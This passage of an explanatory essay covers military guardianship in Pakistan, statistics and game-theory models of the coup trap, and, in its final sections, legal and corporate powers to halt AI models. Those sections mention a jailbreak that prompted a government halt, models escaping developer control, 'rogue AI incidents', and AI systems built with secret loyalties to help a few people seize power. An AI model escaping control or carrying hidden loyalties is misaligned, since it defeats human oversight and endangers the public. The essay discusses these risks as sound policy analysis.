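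Civilian politicians also gained from the bargain. President Asif Ali Zardari of the PPP, who had faced corruption charges, received lifelong immunity, except while he holds another public office. Chatham House mentions reports that Shehbaz Sharif's party agreed after the military guaranteed his government's survival, which would make the military the stronger partner in the exchange.

### What followed in 2026

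In July General Aamer Raza became the first commander of the new nuclear headquarters, according to Astro Awani's *Pakistan namakan panglima Markas Strategik Nasional baharu* (2026). The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026), which parliament passed on 20 August, gives Munir operational command of all three services, makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser and overrides any conflicting law. He can retire or discharge anyone in the armed forces except the few officers whom the constitution requires the president or prime minister to appoint. This concentrates power over officers' careers in one man, whereas in Thailand a committee of commanders controls promotions.

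The cabinet, both houses and the president all approved the law that day. Mahmood Khan Achakzai, the opposition leader, asked for two or three days to read it, and his side walked out when the government refused (The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026)). A second law changed the rules for nuclear command, replacing the chairman, whose post had been abolished, with the army chief.

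The government based its case for the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) on the fighting with India in 2025. In the statement attached to the act, it calls Pakistan's response a "textbook demonstration" of the three services working together. But the services fought under the old command structure, which makes the conflict awkward evidence for the law. The government's argument does fit Shah's account, in which rivalry with India justifies the army's position at home.

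Munir's allies have not obtained every change under discussion. A proposed 28th amendment might reduce the provinces' share of national revenue, which would hurt the PPP in its home province of Sindh. In October a politician named Khuhro called talk of it premature and said the government lacked the votes (The Express Tribune's *Khuhro says centre lacks numbers for 28th amendment* (2026)). Amending the constitution still requires two-thirds of parliament, so civilian parties keep some bargaining power.

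### Guardianship without a promise to leave

Ayub, Zia and Musharraf pushed civilian institutions aside, whereas Munir has sought a privileged place within them. Andreopoulos thinks this arrangement is already proving more durable than a coup and does less harm to Pakistan's standing abroad. He wrote a year after the amendment, which is early to judge durability, since Ayub and Zia each stayed in power for more than ten years.

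The army still fits the broad definition of a guardian, since its commanders have not given up the claim to judge governments. But it no longer fits Stepan's pattern, in which everyone expects soldiers to leave soon. That expectation limited officers because they held offices they would have to give back. Munir does not hold the prime minister's office, so he has nothing to withdraw from, and his powers are set in permanent law. Watmough's "guardian" political order, in which elected officials work around domains that unelected elites control, describes this arrangement better than any of Nordlinger's three types.

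Civilian control requires that officers obey the government even when they disagree, and the amendment makes it much harder for a government to remove one who does not. One can argue that the arrangement is still lawful civilian control, because Parliament granted the powers, the commander answers to the federal government, and nothing in the amendment lets him dismiss a prime minister, as Article 58(2)(b) let a president do. A later parliament could repeal all of it, but a party that wanted to do so would need two-thirds of both houses, after an election held while Munir commanded the army.

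Much of the army's new position is tied to Munir personally, so it could be less permanent than it looks. Generals who might have expected the top post in 2025 or 2028 will retire without it, and some officers may turn against the arrangement because it blocks their careers. When Munir's term ends in 2030, the government can extend it, promote his successor to five-star rank or appoint an ordinary general. A prime minister could dismiss the commander without a two-thirds vote, as Sharif tried to do in 1999, only if the commander were an ordinary general.

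## Why one intervention leads to another: incentives, formal models and statistics

Countries that have had one coup are more likely than others to have another, a pattern researchers call the coup trap. One explanation is that a coup changes how officers, politicians and voters behave, which may make the next one easier or more tempting. Another is that the country may have lasting problems, such as poverty or weak parties, that cause each coup separately. If lasting problems are the cause, preventing one coup does little to prevent later ones.

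### Power without responsibility

Huntington thought guardianship makes both civilians and soldiers behave worse. Elected politicians are held responsible for the country's problems, but they know the army can veto their decisions and will stop them from building an organisation strong enough to resist it. Officers have the power but can escape the results of using it by handing government back when its problems become too much for them.

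He concluded that in practice the arrangement seems to "bring out the worst in both sides". He also considered the opposite view, that it might work as a system of checks and balances, with politicians governing carefully to avoid a coup and officers behaving well to avoid the trouble of governing. He asserted his conclusion more than he proved it, but Brazil offers some support. A party that can hope for help from the military has less reason to win over voters, and after the UDN lost the presidential election of 1955, its leaders asked officers to block the winner.

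Guardians also assume that a crisis comes from a few bad leaders and will end when they are gone, but those leaders' voters remain. Each veto coup gives officers another reason to intervene again to keep the excluded group out of office, because its leaders may take revenge.

Argentina was Huntington's clearest example. The army overthrew President Juan Perón in 1955 and soon let civilians govern again, but excluded Perón's followers. In March 1962 the Peronists won 35 percent of the vote and ten of fourteen provincial governorships. The army cancelled the results and removed President Arturo Frondizi, who had tried to work with the Peronists. It kept them out of the next election, which Arturo Illia won with 26 percent of the vote, and removed Illia in 1966. By then, Huntington wrote, the army had become one more contestant in politics and could no longer claim to be an impartial guarantor.

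He thought that an army in this position has four options, each with its own cost:

| | Keep the excluded group out | Let the group take part |
|---|---|---|
| **Return power to civilians** | Argentina after 1955: the army soon has to intervene again | Turkey after 1960: works if the group's new leaders and the officers both compromise |
| **Keep power** | Brazil after 1964: the army needs more and more repression | Perón in the 1940s: the leader gains a mass following but loses the army's support |

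In 1968 Huntington was hopeful about Turkey, where the Justice Party had taken office in 1965 with the support of Menderes's old voters. He expected the army to stay out of politics until a new group, perhaps the urban workers, demanded a share of power. The army's 1971 memorandum came nine months after huge workers' demonstrations, so his prediction was a good one, although the commanders were also trying to stop a plot by their own radical officers.

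But Huntington also argued that a succession of coups eventually makes further coups harder, because unions and other groups learn to resist with strikes or weapons. He cited figures from the political scientist Martin Needler, in which 81 percent of Latin American coups between 1935 and 1944 involved little violence, compared with 68 percent in the next decade and 33 percent in the one after that. If he was right, the trap should weaken with time, but a country may leave it through civil war as well as peaceful change.

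### Coups near elections

Needler also found that the share of Latin American coups occurring in the twelve months before a scheduled election or the four months after one rose from 12 percent in 1935–44 to 32 percent in 1945–54 and 56 percent in 1955–64. Over the same decades, the share of coups that aimed to change the economic and social order fell from 50 to 23 to 17 percent. Huntington used both trends as evidence that the veto coup was replacing the reforming coup.

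Needler's window is sixteen months long, so if coups happened at random, about 33 percent would fall inside it in a country that votes every four years and about 22 percent in one that votes every six. In the first trend, the figure for 1945–54 is therefore close to what chance would produce, while the figure for 1955–64 is far above it. Part of the rise may reflect a larger number of scheduled elections, since a country that holds none cannot have a coup near one.

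The figures suggest that coups against a popular party come in series because officers face the same decision at each new election, but they do not show that one coup causes another.

### A model of a party that expects a coup

Many defenders of guardian armies believe that the threat of a coup keeps radical parties moderate. Pokladniková and Yildiz (2007), in *Moderation of an Ideological Party*, use game theory to argue that it usually does the reverse. Their model has two terms of office and proceeds as follows:

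1. Voters choose between an ideological party and a fixed alternative, which is the policy that the state's own officials prefer. Voters do not know how extreme the party is.
2. If the party wins, it chooses a policy for its first term, and voters see what it does.
3. Voters choose again.
4. If the party wins again, the state overrides the result with probability q and imposes its own policy. If the state does not intervene, the party does exactly what it wants, because it faces no further election.

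A party that wants a second term may have to hide its real aims during the first. Whether hiding them is worthwhile depends on how extreme the party is and how likely it is to keep power.

Suppose policies lie on a line. The median voter, whose vote decides the election, wants policy 0. The state wants −1, and the party wants some policy z, which is 0 or higher. Everyone's loss from a policy is the square of its distance from the policy they want. Suppose also that voters will re-elect the party only if its first-term policy is 0.

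A party that moderates accepts a loss of z² in its first term, which it could have avoided by choosing z. In return it wins the second election. If the state does not intervene, the party then gets its own policy instead of the state's, which saves it a loss of (1 + z)². The chance of keeping office is 1 − q, so the party moderates if

(1 − q)(1 + z)² ≥ z².

Let r be the square root of 1 − q. Taking square roots of both sides gives r(1 + z) ≥ z, so the most extreme party willing to moderate is at z = r/(1 − r).

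| Chance of intervention (q) | r | Most extreme party that moderates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.36 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |

A party at 4 loses 16 now by moderating, and a secure second term would be worth 25. If q is 0.19, the second term is worth about 20 on average, so the party moderates. If q is 0.36, it is worth exactly 16, and the party is indifferent. If q is 0.75, it is worth only about 6, so the party follows its real programme while it can. The threat has removed its reason to moderate, because the army may overthrow it even if it does.

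The voters' standard has been fixed at 0 so far, but in the full model it also changes. Voters know that a moderate record may be a pretence. When intervention becomes less likely, pretending becomes worthwhile for more extreme parties, so voters trust a moderate record less and demand an even more moderate one. Pokladniková and Yildiz prove that their main result still holds. If q falls by the same amount for every first-term policy, a party of any given type chooses a policy at least as moderate as before. The proof compares whole sets of possible equilibria and requires that q not rise too steeply as the party's policy becomes more extreme.

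Moderation can also go too far. If q is close to zero, nearly every party pretends, and voters re-elect only a party that copies the state's policy of −1. The median voter does not want that policy either, so the best q for that voter is above zero.

### The best rule for intervening

Pokladniková and Yildiz prove that, in their model, making a coup more likely against a party that governs more radically does not help the median voter. The best rule is a constant chance of a coup, q, regardless of what the party did in its first term.

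The reason is that a graduated threat would show voters which parties are mildest. Those parties would choose even milder policies than voters require, to make a coup less likely. Voters would then know that a party that only just met their standard was one of the more extreme ones, and they would be less willing to re-elect it. More extreme parties would lose their reward for moderation and stop moderating. Under a constant q, mild and fairly extreme parties behave alike in the first term, so voters can't tell them apart but are still willing to re-elect them.

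A constant chance of losing the second term affects a party's calculations in the same way as a longer wait for it. A state could therefore promise never to intervene and set the time between elections so that the party cares the right amount about its next term. In this sense, the two economists say that elections are a better incentive than the threat of a coup.

They describe the best q as very small, but this depends on which parties are likely. In the example above, if parties are spread evenly over the relevant range, voters will accept a mixture that runs from 0 to about 1.7, and the best q is about 0.6. Terms would then have to be long enough for a party to value the next term at only 40 percent of the current one. The result still favours elections over coups, but does not favour frequent ones.

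The model assumes that the state can act only at the next election. If it could act immediately, and coups did society no harm, the best rule would be to remove any party as soon as it governed to the extreme side of the median voter. That is roughly what guardian armies claim to do. Pokladniková and Yildiz argue that real coups are too harmful for this to be worthwhile, so they disagree with defenders of guardianship largely about how much harm a coup does.

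The model also assumes that the second election takes place and is honest, but a radical party might use its first term to prevent a real second vote. In an extension, the party can attempt its own coup, with a small chance of success. A lower q still leads to more moderate policies and does not make the party more likely to attempt its coup. But the model does not cover a party that slowly takes over the courts and the press while still winning elections. This limits its use for Turkey, where the AKP's moderation after 2002, which Pokladniková and Yildiz cite, did not last after the army's threat faded.

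The basic model takes q as given, so it cannot produce a cycle of coups. It would if it were extended so that each coup made people expect another. Parties would then have less reason to moderate, and their radical policies would give officers a new reason to act. In another extension, an officer decides whether to intervene by weighing the difficulty of a coup against the policy he expects from the party. If coups become harder to carry out, the party moderates. Making coups harder would therefore weaken the cycle by deterring officers and by giving them less reason to intervene.

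### Why an army that expects cuts is hard to send home

Officers in that model care about policy, while those in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) care about their own incomes. In the 2010 model, a rich elite builds a large army to prevent democracy. If repression fails, a democratic government inherits soldiers it does not need and cannot dismiss for one period. The soldiers know it will disband them as soon as it can.

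A soldier who stays loyal receives his wage now and then lives as an ordinary worker, with an income of a in each later period. If he joins a coup, he loses the present wage but has a chance γ of living under military rule, where he would receive a higher income, w. Future income counts for less than present income, and each period's delay multiplies its value by β. The government can prevent a coup only if it pays each soldier at least

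β/(1 − β) × γ × (w − a).

The last two terms give the expected gain per period from attempting a coup. The first term converts that gain, which starts next period and lasts forever, into its present value.

Suppose that β is 0.9, that soldiers would receive 3 under military rule, and that workers receive 1 in a democracy. The necessary payment to each soldier is then 18γ, where γ is the chance that a coup succeeds. A government can raise at most 3 per soldier, since the junta in the model already taxes as much as it can and spends everything on soldiers. A democratic government can therefore buy off the army if a coup has less than a one in six chance of success. If the chance is one in two, each soldier would want 9, which is more than any government could raise.

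The elite in the same model has a much easier task because it will go on needing soldiers, so it can credibly promise them steady pay. With the same numbers and an even chance of a successful coup, 1.8 per period would be enough. A democracy could also afford this, and both sides would gain from the deal. But soldiers would not believe the offer, because the government would break its promise once they could no longer threaten it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it.

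The timing of coups in two of the four countries fits this reasoning. Thai commanders overthrew Chatichai in 1991 when they expected him to help remove them, and Pakistan's army overthrew Sharif on the day he dismissed its chief. Both leaders threatened particular commanders rather than the army's size, but the problem is similar because a dismissed general cannot rely on a politician's promise to treat him well.

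With reserved powers, such as control over its own promotions or immunity that politicians cannot easily repeal, an army does not have to trust a government's promises. Such powers should make officers more willing to leave office, which would explain why guardian armies negotiate for them so carefully. They also preserve the army's ability to return, so they may make the next coup easier as well as the present withdrawal.

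In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, greater inequality also makes coups more likely, because soldiers have more to gain from military rule and less to look forward to as ordinary workers. The model also implies that a foreign threat makes democracy safer, because a government that needs its army for defence can credibly promise to keep it. Pakistan fits this second conclusion poorly, since it has had repeated coups even though its governments have always wanted a large army to face India. In Shah's account, officers came to believe because of this rivalry that they had to supervise politicians, a motive that a model based on pay leaves out.

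The model also explains a single coup better than a series of them. In the model, military rule is permanent once it begins, and a failed coup leads directly to a secure democracy. To describe a guardian army, it would have to include the possibility that soldiers withdraw and then face the same choice under the next government.

### Statistical studies of the coup trap

In *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (1990), Londregan and Poole analysed 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poor countries have more coups, but coups might also make countries poor, so their analysis allowed for influence in both directions. They found that higher income makes a coup less likely, and that a past coup makes another more likely even after accounting for income.

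The Globalist reports that a "classic study", apparently Londregan and Poole's, found that each doubling of income per head reduces the chance of a successful military coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. It describes the trap as a circle in which poverty causes coups and political instability slows growth, but Londregan and Poole found little evidence that coups reduce growth. In their results, then, one coup seems to lead to another mainly through some political mechanism.

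Later research generally supports the view that past coups predict future ones. *The Coup Trap*, a short review of the research, cites Belkin and Schofer's 2003 study and Londregan and Poole's for the finding that countries with a history of coups are "much more likely" to have more. It adds that economic development and competitive elections affect the risk, and that a country will remain at higher risk until such conditions change.

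Latin America has the longest record to study. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán's *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, which uses data on 18 countries there over the whole twentieth century, found that recent coups raise the risk that a president will be overthrown, and that open political competition ends the cycle. A party that expects a fair chance at the next election has less reason to ask officers for help.

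Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, extended this work with a new dataset of more than 320 coups in the same number of countries between 1900 and 2014. Just under half of the coups removed the president. He used event history models, which estimate how the risk of an event changes over time, and then checked the results against memoirs, interviews and newspapers. The models predicted 80 percent of the successful coups. About half of the successful coups they missed took place in the early twentieth century, and the rest arose from severe conflicts between presidents and legislatures.

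The models also predicted some coups that never happened. In many of these cases, Lehoucq found an "atmosphere of crisis", a widespread belief that an unpopular president would soon fall. Plotters use such a belief to recruit others, which fits Esen's account of how Turkish officers chose sides. This is one way past coups could cause later ones, because people are quicker to expect a president to fall in a country where several have fallen already.

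Lehoucq attributes the coup trap to the formal and informal rules of political competition. The causation may run the other way, because frequent coups make it hard to keep elections open and fair. His cases also show that countries can escape the trap without open competition. Civilian coalitions in Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay negotiated electoral settlements, but rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua ended the cycle by purging the security forces and building lasting dictatorships.

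*Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project published by the London School of Economics, finds that countries with a coup in the past five years have a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. But the military's influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. This suggests that the powers a guardian army keeps between coups may be a better guide to the risk of another coup than the date of the last one.

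Coups also endanger the people who carry them out. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a thesis with data from 1945 to 2024, finds that leaders who took office through a coup stayed there for a much shorter time and faced a higher risk of removal than leaders who used an "autocoup", in which an incumbent illegally extends his power. Part of the coup trap may therefore be officers overthrowing one another, as Thai officers often did before 1991.

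### Telling a past coup from a lasting cause

Past and future coups can be strongly correlated even when no coup has any effect on the next. Suppose that 20 of 100 countries are fragile and have a 20 percent chance of a coup each year, while the other 80 are stable and have a 1 percent chance. Past coups don't change these chances in either group.

Suppose that a coup has no effect on the risk of another, but that fragile countries are more prone to coups. In an average year there are about five coups, four of them in fragile countries. The countries that had a coup are therefore mostly fragile, and about 17 percent of them will have another the next year, compared with about 4 percent of the countries that had none. A researcher who could not see which countries were fragile would wrongly conclude that a coup quadruples the risk of another.

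Researchers try to remove this problem by controlling for income, growth and type of government, but they can control only for causes they can measure. Officers' belief that they are entitled to judge governments is hard to measure, and it may explain both the first coup and the fifth. Another approach compares each country with itself at different times. This removes the effect of anything about the country that never changes, but not of conditions that last for thirty years and then fade, as the army's civilian alliances did in Turkey.

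A third approach compares countries where a coup succeeded with countries where one failed. Both had plotters willing to act, so they are more alike than countries with and without coup attempts. The comparison is still imperfect because plotters are more likely to succeed where more officers and civilians agree with them, and that agreement may also encourage the next attempt.

Controlling for too many variables can also be misleading. Suppose a coup raises the risk of another mainly by giving the army a larger role in government. A study that holds the army's role constant will then find that the coup itself had little effect, because the study has excluded the main way the coup raised the risk. This may be one reason recent coups look so much less important than military influence in the LSE project.

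Case histories are better at showing that one coup directly influenced another. Thai officers decided in 2014 to stay in power because they thought the coup of 2006 had "wasted" its chance. Turkey's colonels revolted in 1962 and 1963 partly because they had seen a small group succeed in 1960. But such cases cannot show how often one coup influences another or how large the effect is.

### Interventions that the data miss

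A coup-trap study can only link interventions that are in its dataset. Researchers commonly count only open attempts to remove a government, and many treat an attempt as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least a week. Under these rules, an army that acts by ultimatum is much harder to classify than one that seizes the radio station.

The number of interventions recorded for Turkey depends heavily on a dataset's coding rules. A dataset limited to successful, direct seizures of power would include only 1960 and 1980. Counting memoranda would add 1971 and 1997, and counting failed attempts would add 1962, 1963 and 2016. Without these additions, Turkey's record looks like two separate crises twenty years apart rather than a habit, so a strict definition may understate how often guardian armies return to politics.

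Some datasets reduce the problem by recording different kinds of events separately. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois, which revised the codebook for its coup data in February 2026, sorts coups into several categories and defines their outcomes. Users can then test whether a finding depends on which events they include.

Data on who governs a country can also miss military interventions. Two leading datasets classify each country once a year, one on 1 January and the other on 31 December (Geddes, Frantz and Wright 2014, *Military Rule*). A junta that took power in February and left in November of the same year would appear in neither. Nordlinger's moderators would not appear either, however long their influence lasted, because they leave civilians in office.

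Researchers also disagree about what counts as military rule. One dataset includes every dictatorship whose leader is or was an officer, which gives 1,737 country-years of military rule between 1946 and 2008 (a country-year is one country in one year). Geddes and colleagues include only regimes in which other senior officers can restrain the leader, which gives 575. They classify a general who has escaped his colleagues' control, such as Idi Amin in Uganda, as a "personalist" dictator. Two studies that use different datasets can therefore reach opposite conclusions about "military regimes" without either being wrong.

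### Why military regimes leave, and what follows

On the narrower definition, military regimes give up power more readily than other dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues compare how three kinds of regime ended between 1946 and 2010:

| | Military | Dominant party | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended by force | 43% | 64% | Over 90% |
| Followed by democracy | Nearly 62% | Under 45% | 36% |
| Members of the old regime ran in the election that ended it | 19% | 83% | 78% |

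The article is inconsistent about what counts as force. Its text lists insurgency, popular uprising and invasion, while its chart's caption adds coups. The gap between the three types is wide enough that the inconsistency probably does not change their order.

Geddes and colleagues argue that officers often care more about keeping the army united than about staying in government. When they disagree about policy or face a crisis, they can return to barracks and continue their careers, an option that party bosses and personal dictators lack. Officers also tend to negotiate their departure and seldom stand in the election that follows, which gives them less reason to harass the opposition.

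These findings conflict with the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, in which soldiers never give up power. Military regimes don't last as long as other dictatorships or democracies. The two accounts agree more closely on why officers bargain before they leave. An army that fears cuts or trials has good reason to settle its terms while it still governs, and the Brazilian and Turkish armies both secured legal protection this way.

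An army that leaves power readily may still return. The figures record only the type of government that directly followed a military regime, so a democracy that lasts two years counts the same as one that lasts fifty. Officers who withdraw to keep the army united also preserve its ability to act together later. Burma's General Ne Win took power in 1958, held elections in 1960 and handed over to the winner, U Nu, whom he had replaced two years earlier. Huntington calls the handover reluctant but honest. In 1962 Ne Win overthrew U Nu again, jailed him and made it clear that he would stay in power this time.

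## AI companies and agencies with a standing power to intervene

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and some members of the US Congress want the government to have a lasting power to stop dangerous AI models. AI companies already have a similar power over their own models. Guardian armies also claim a lasting right to stop others when the army sees a danger. Their record shows why it matters who decides that the danger is real, who can overrule that decision, what enforces it and what ends it.

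The comparison with guardian armies is an inference. Anthropic compares the power to halt a model with emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals, and its critics mostly argue about how strict a regulator should be. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a few people could use AI to seize power, not how a regulator might behave over decades.

### OpenAI's duty to humanity

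OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said in its 2018 charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests first, and company directors normally owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

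In its charter, OpenAI claims to serve humanity, much as officers claim to act for the nation, and both present this duty as above ordinary interests. Humanity cannot tell OpenAI's directors that they have misunderstood its wishes, just as Atatürk could not correct the Turkish generals who spoke for him. But the charter is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct and gives it no authority over anyone else. OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions for keeping that promise exist.

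OpenAI's nonprofit board had a more definite power, which was to dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

Unlike an army, the board had a legal right to act, but it failed because the people it depended on would not accept the decision. Stepan similarly found that coups in Brazil failed without civilian consent. However, the board did not present the dismissal as a response to a dangerous model, so employees might react differently to an intervention over safety.

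### Companies that hold back their strongest models

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly. According to Scientific American, the company said Mythos was too good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did let selected organisations use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. In early June it offered the public a related model, Fable 5, with extra safeguards.

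Anthropic decided that the danger was real, enforced the decision by controlling access to its own computers, and chose when to relax the restriction, all without needing outside approval. This is ordinary for a company, which can decline to sell a product without overriding anybody, whereas a general who removes a prime minister overrides the voters' choice.

Guardian armies often have their own interests in the dangers they announce, and critics suspect the same of AI companies. Scientific American reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings as a business strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and leading the race that Amodei wanted to slow. He asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A commercial motive is a good reason to want someone else to check a warning, even though it does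 not make the warning false.

Amodei partly agrees. He wrote in November 2026 that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes some limits that Anthropic has nevertheless adopted for itself. The company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on better models, and it delayed training its next model from November to January. It can drop these limits when it likes.

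### The government halts two models in June 2026

On 10 June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have a legal power to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the government used an existing power to place export controls on his company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access to both. Masnick, writing on the technology site Techdirt, reports that the trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had told the government about it.

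The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The executive branch had decided there was a danger, imposed the halt and ended it, without first having to persuade a judge. Of the examples here, this one worked most like a guardian's intervention, although elected politicians ordered it and the company had to obey.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the government should be able to halt a model first and argue afterwards. But he calls the June halt "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it permanently damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

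### The leaked bill of October 2026

In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, notes that its 37 pages never mention the company, but Anthropic confirmed that it was sharing the text. The draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Under its terms, a dangerous model would pass through the following steps:

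1. Outside evaluators assess the developer's models every 180 days. The developer may pay them, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
2. An evaluator who finds an imminent threat tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
3. The department asks the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model.
4. If the judge agrees, the first suspension lasts 45 days.

According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the threat must involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause must be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

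The draft therefore separates the official who sees a danger from the judge who decides whether it is real. A guardian army does both jobs. In Pakistan, judges ruled on coups only after the generals had taken power, and usually approved them.

Critics think the draft protects companies too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of not suspending the model. Evaluators would also certify themselves, so developers could look for lenient ones.

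Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but he accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government can never use it. Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with workplaces and chemicals cause ordinary harms, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be impossible to undo. If he is right about the danger, a court that takes weeks to decide could act too late.

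Pakistan's experience with Article 58(2)(b) shows the opposite risk, because courts reviewed a president's dismissal of a government after it had happened and did not reliably undo the damage. One compromise would let an agency halt a model quickly, but the halt would expire after a few days unless a court renewed it.

Anthropic's draft would also bar every other federal department and officer from suspending a model, according to The News International. Cimino says the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. If he is right, the government could still repeat what it did in June without going through the court.

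### Amodei's November proposal

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for a stronger government role. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow development. The government, or testers it licenses, would examine the most advanced models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases if the risk to the public was "unacceptable". Evaluators inside the companies would have roughly the same access as employees.

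"Unacceptable risk" is a much broader standard than the draft bill's 50 casualties or $1 billion. It would let an agency act on dangers that nobody foresaw when Congress passed the law, but would also leave more to the agency's judgement. Article 58(2)(b) gave Pakistan's presidents similar freedom. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". How much protection this gives would depend on details such as whether the agency must publish its evidence.

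He also wants companies to stay legally liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would stop a company from blaming the regulator for every bad outcome. This matters because Huntington thought guardianship failed partly by separating power from responsibility. A regulator has a similar problem, since the public may blame it for a disaster it allowed but is less likely to notice a useful model it blocked.

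| Power | Who decides | Who can overrule | What enforces it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | The directors | Courts in law; staff and investors in practice | Dismissal of the chief executive | A later decision by the board |
| Anthropic's limits on Mythos | The company | Nobody outside it | Control of its own computers | The company's choice |
| Export controls of June 2026 | The executive branch | Courts, to a limited extent | Export law | The executive's choice |
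| Draft bill of October 2026 | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Higher courts | A court order | 45 days at first |
| Amodei's proposal of November 2026 | The government, after testing | Probably the courts | Federal law | Left open |

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies have no armies, and a company that tried to stop a rival's research by force would be committing a crime for which police could arrest its managers. A regulator can rely on the state to enforce its decisions, but its authority comes from a law that the legislature can amend or repeal. Guardian armies have claimed a right to intervene that no legislature clearly gave them, and politicians who tried to take it away risked a coup.

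Courts can review the decisions of companies and agencies, which usually obey even rulings they dislike. Judges in Pakistan could not count on a general in power to do the same. A regulator created by law is therefore closer to Brazil's emperor, whose moderating power came from the constitution, than to the officers who later claimed that power. But even a lawful arbiter can be a party to the disputes it settles, as the emperor was.

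Four coups in a country suggest that its political system is failing, but a regulator that blocks four AI models may simply be doing its job. The statistics on the coup trap do not show that blocking one model would make blocking another more likely.

### Seizing power with fewer people

These differences exist partly because using force requires people, who can refuse. In their summary, *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could change this. They observe that even dictators now rely on others, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. They consider future systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and attacking computer networks. If such systems could also do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group might no longer need much human cooperation.

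They identify three ways in which this could happen:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** The head of a government or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalties.** Someone could build a hidden allegiance into systems that other people then use and trust.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people could control capabilities that nobody else has.

They think the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that established democracies would be at risk too. Their argument concerns systems that do not fully exist yet, and it depends on plotters being able to rely on them. Hashim refers to a summer of "rogue AI incidents" in 2026, which suggests that developers cannot yet guarantee whom their systems will obey. Rival companies or governments with equally capable systems might also resist.

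AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with the report's first author, begins with how to stage a coup without AI. The consequences for guardian armies are a further inference, though a fairly direct one. Stepan's pattern depended on undecided officers who watched civilian opinion. Machines that obeyed a single leader would not waver as those officers did, so civilian disapproval would be much less likely to stop a coup. They would also have no careers to protect, which has been one reason for armies to return to barracks.

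The same argument applies to OpenAI's employees, whose threat to leave brought Sam Altman back as CEO in 2023. Their threat would have been weaker if AI systems could have done their jobs.

Standing powers to stop AI could reduce this danger or increase it. A company that holds back its strongest model keeps it from criminals, but also gives its leaders exclusive access. A regulator that could block only public releases would leave that problem in place, which is a good reason for Amodei's proposal to cover internal use. But a president who could block companies' models while the armed forces kept using their own would gain exclusive access lawfully. To prevent that, the limits would have to apply to the government's systems too, and people outside the president's control would have to be able to inspect those systems.
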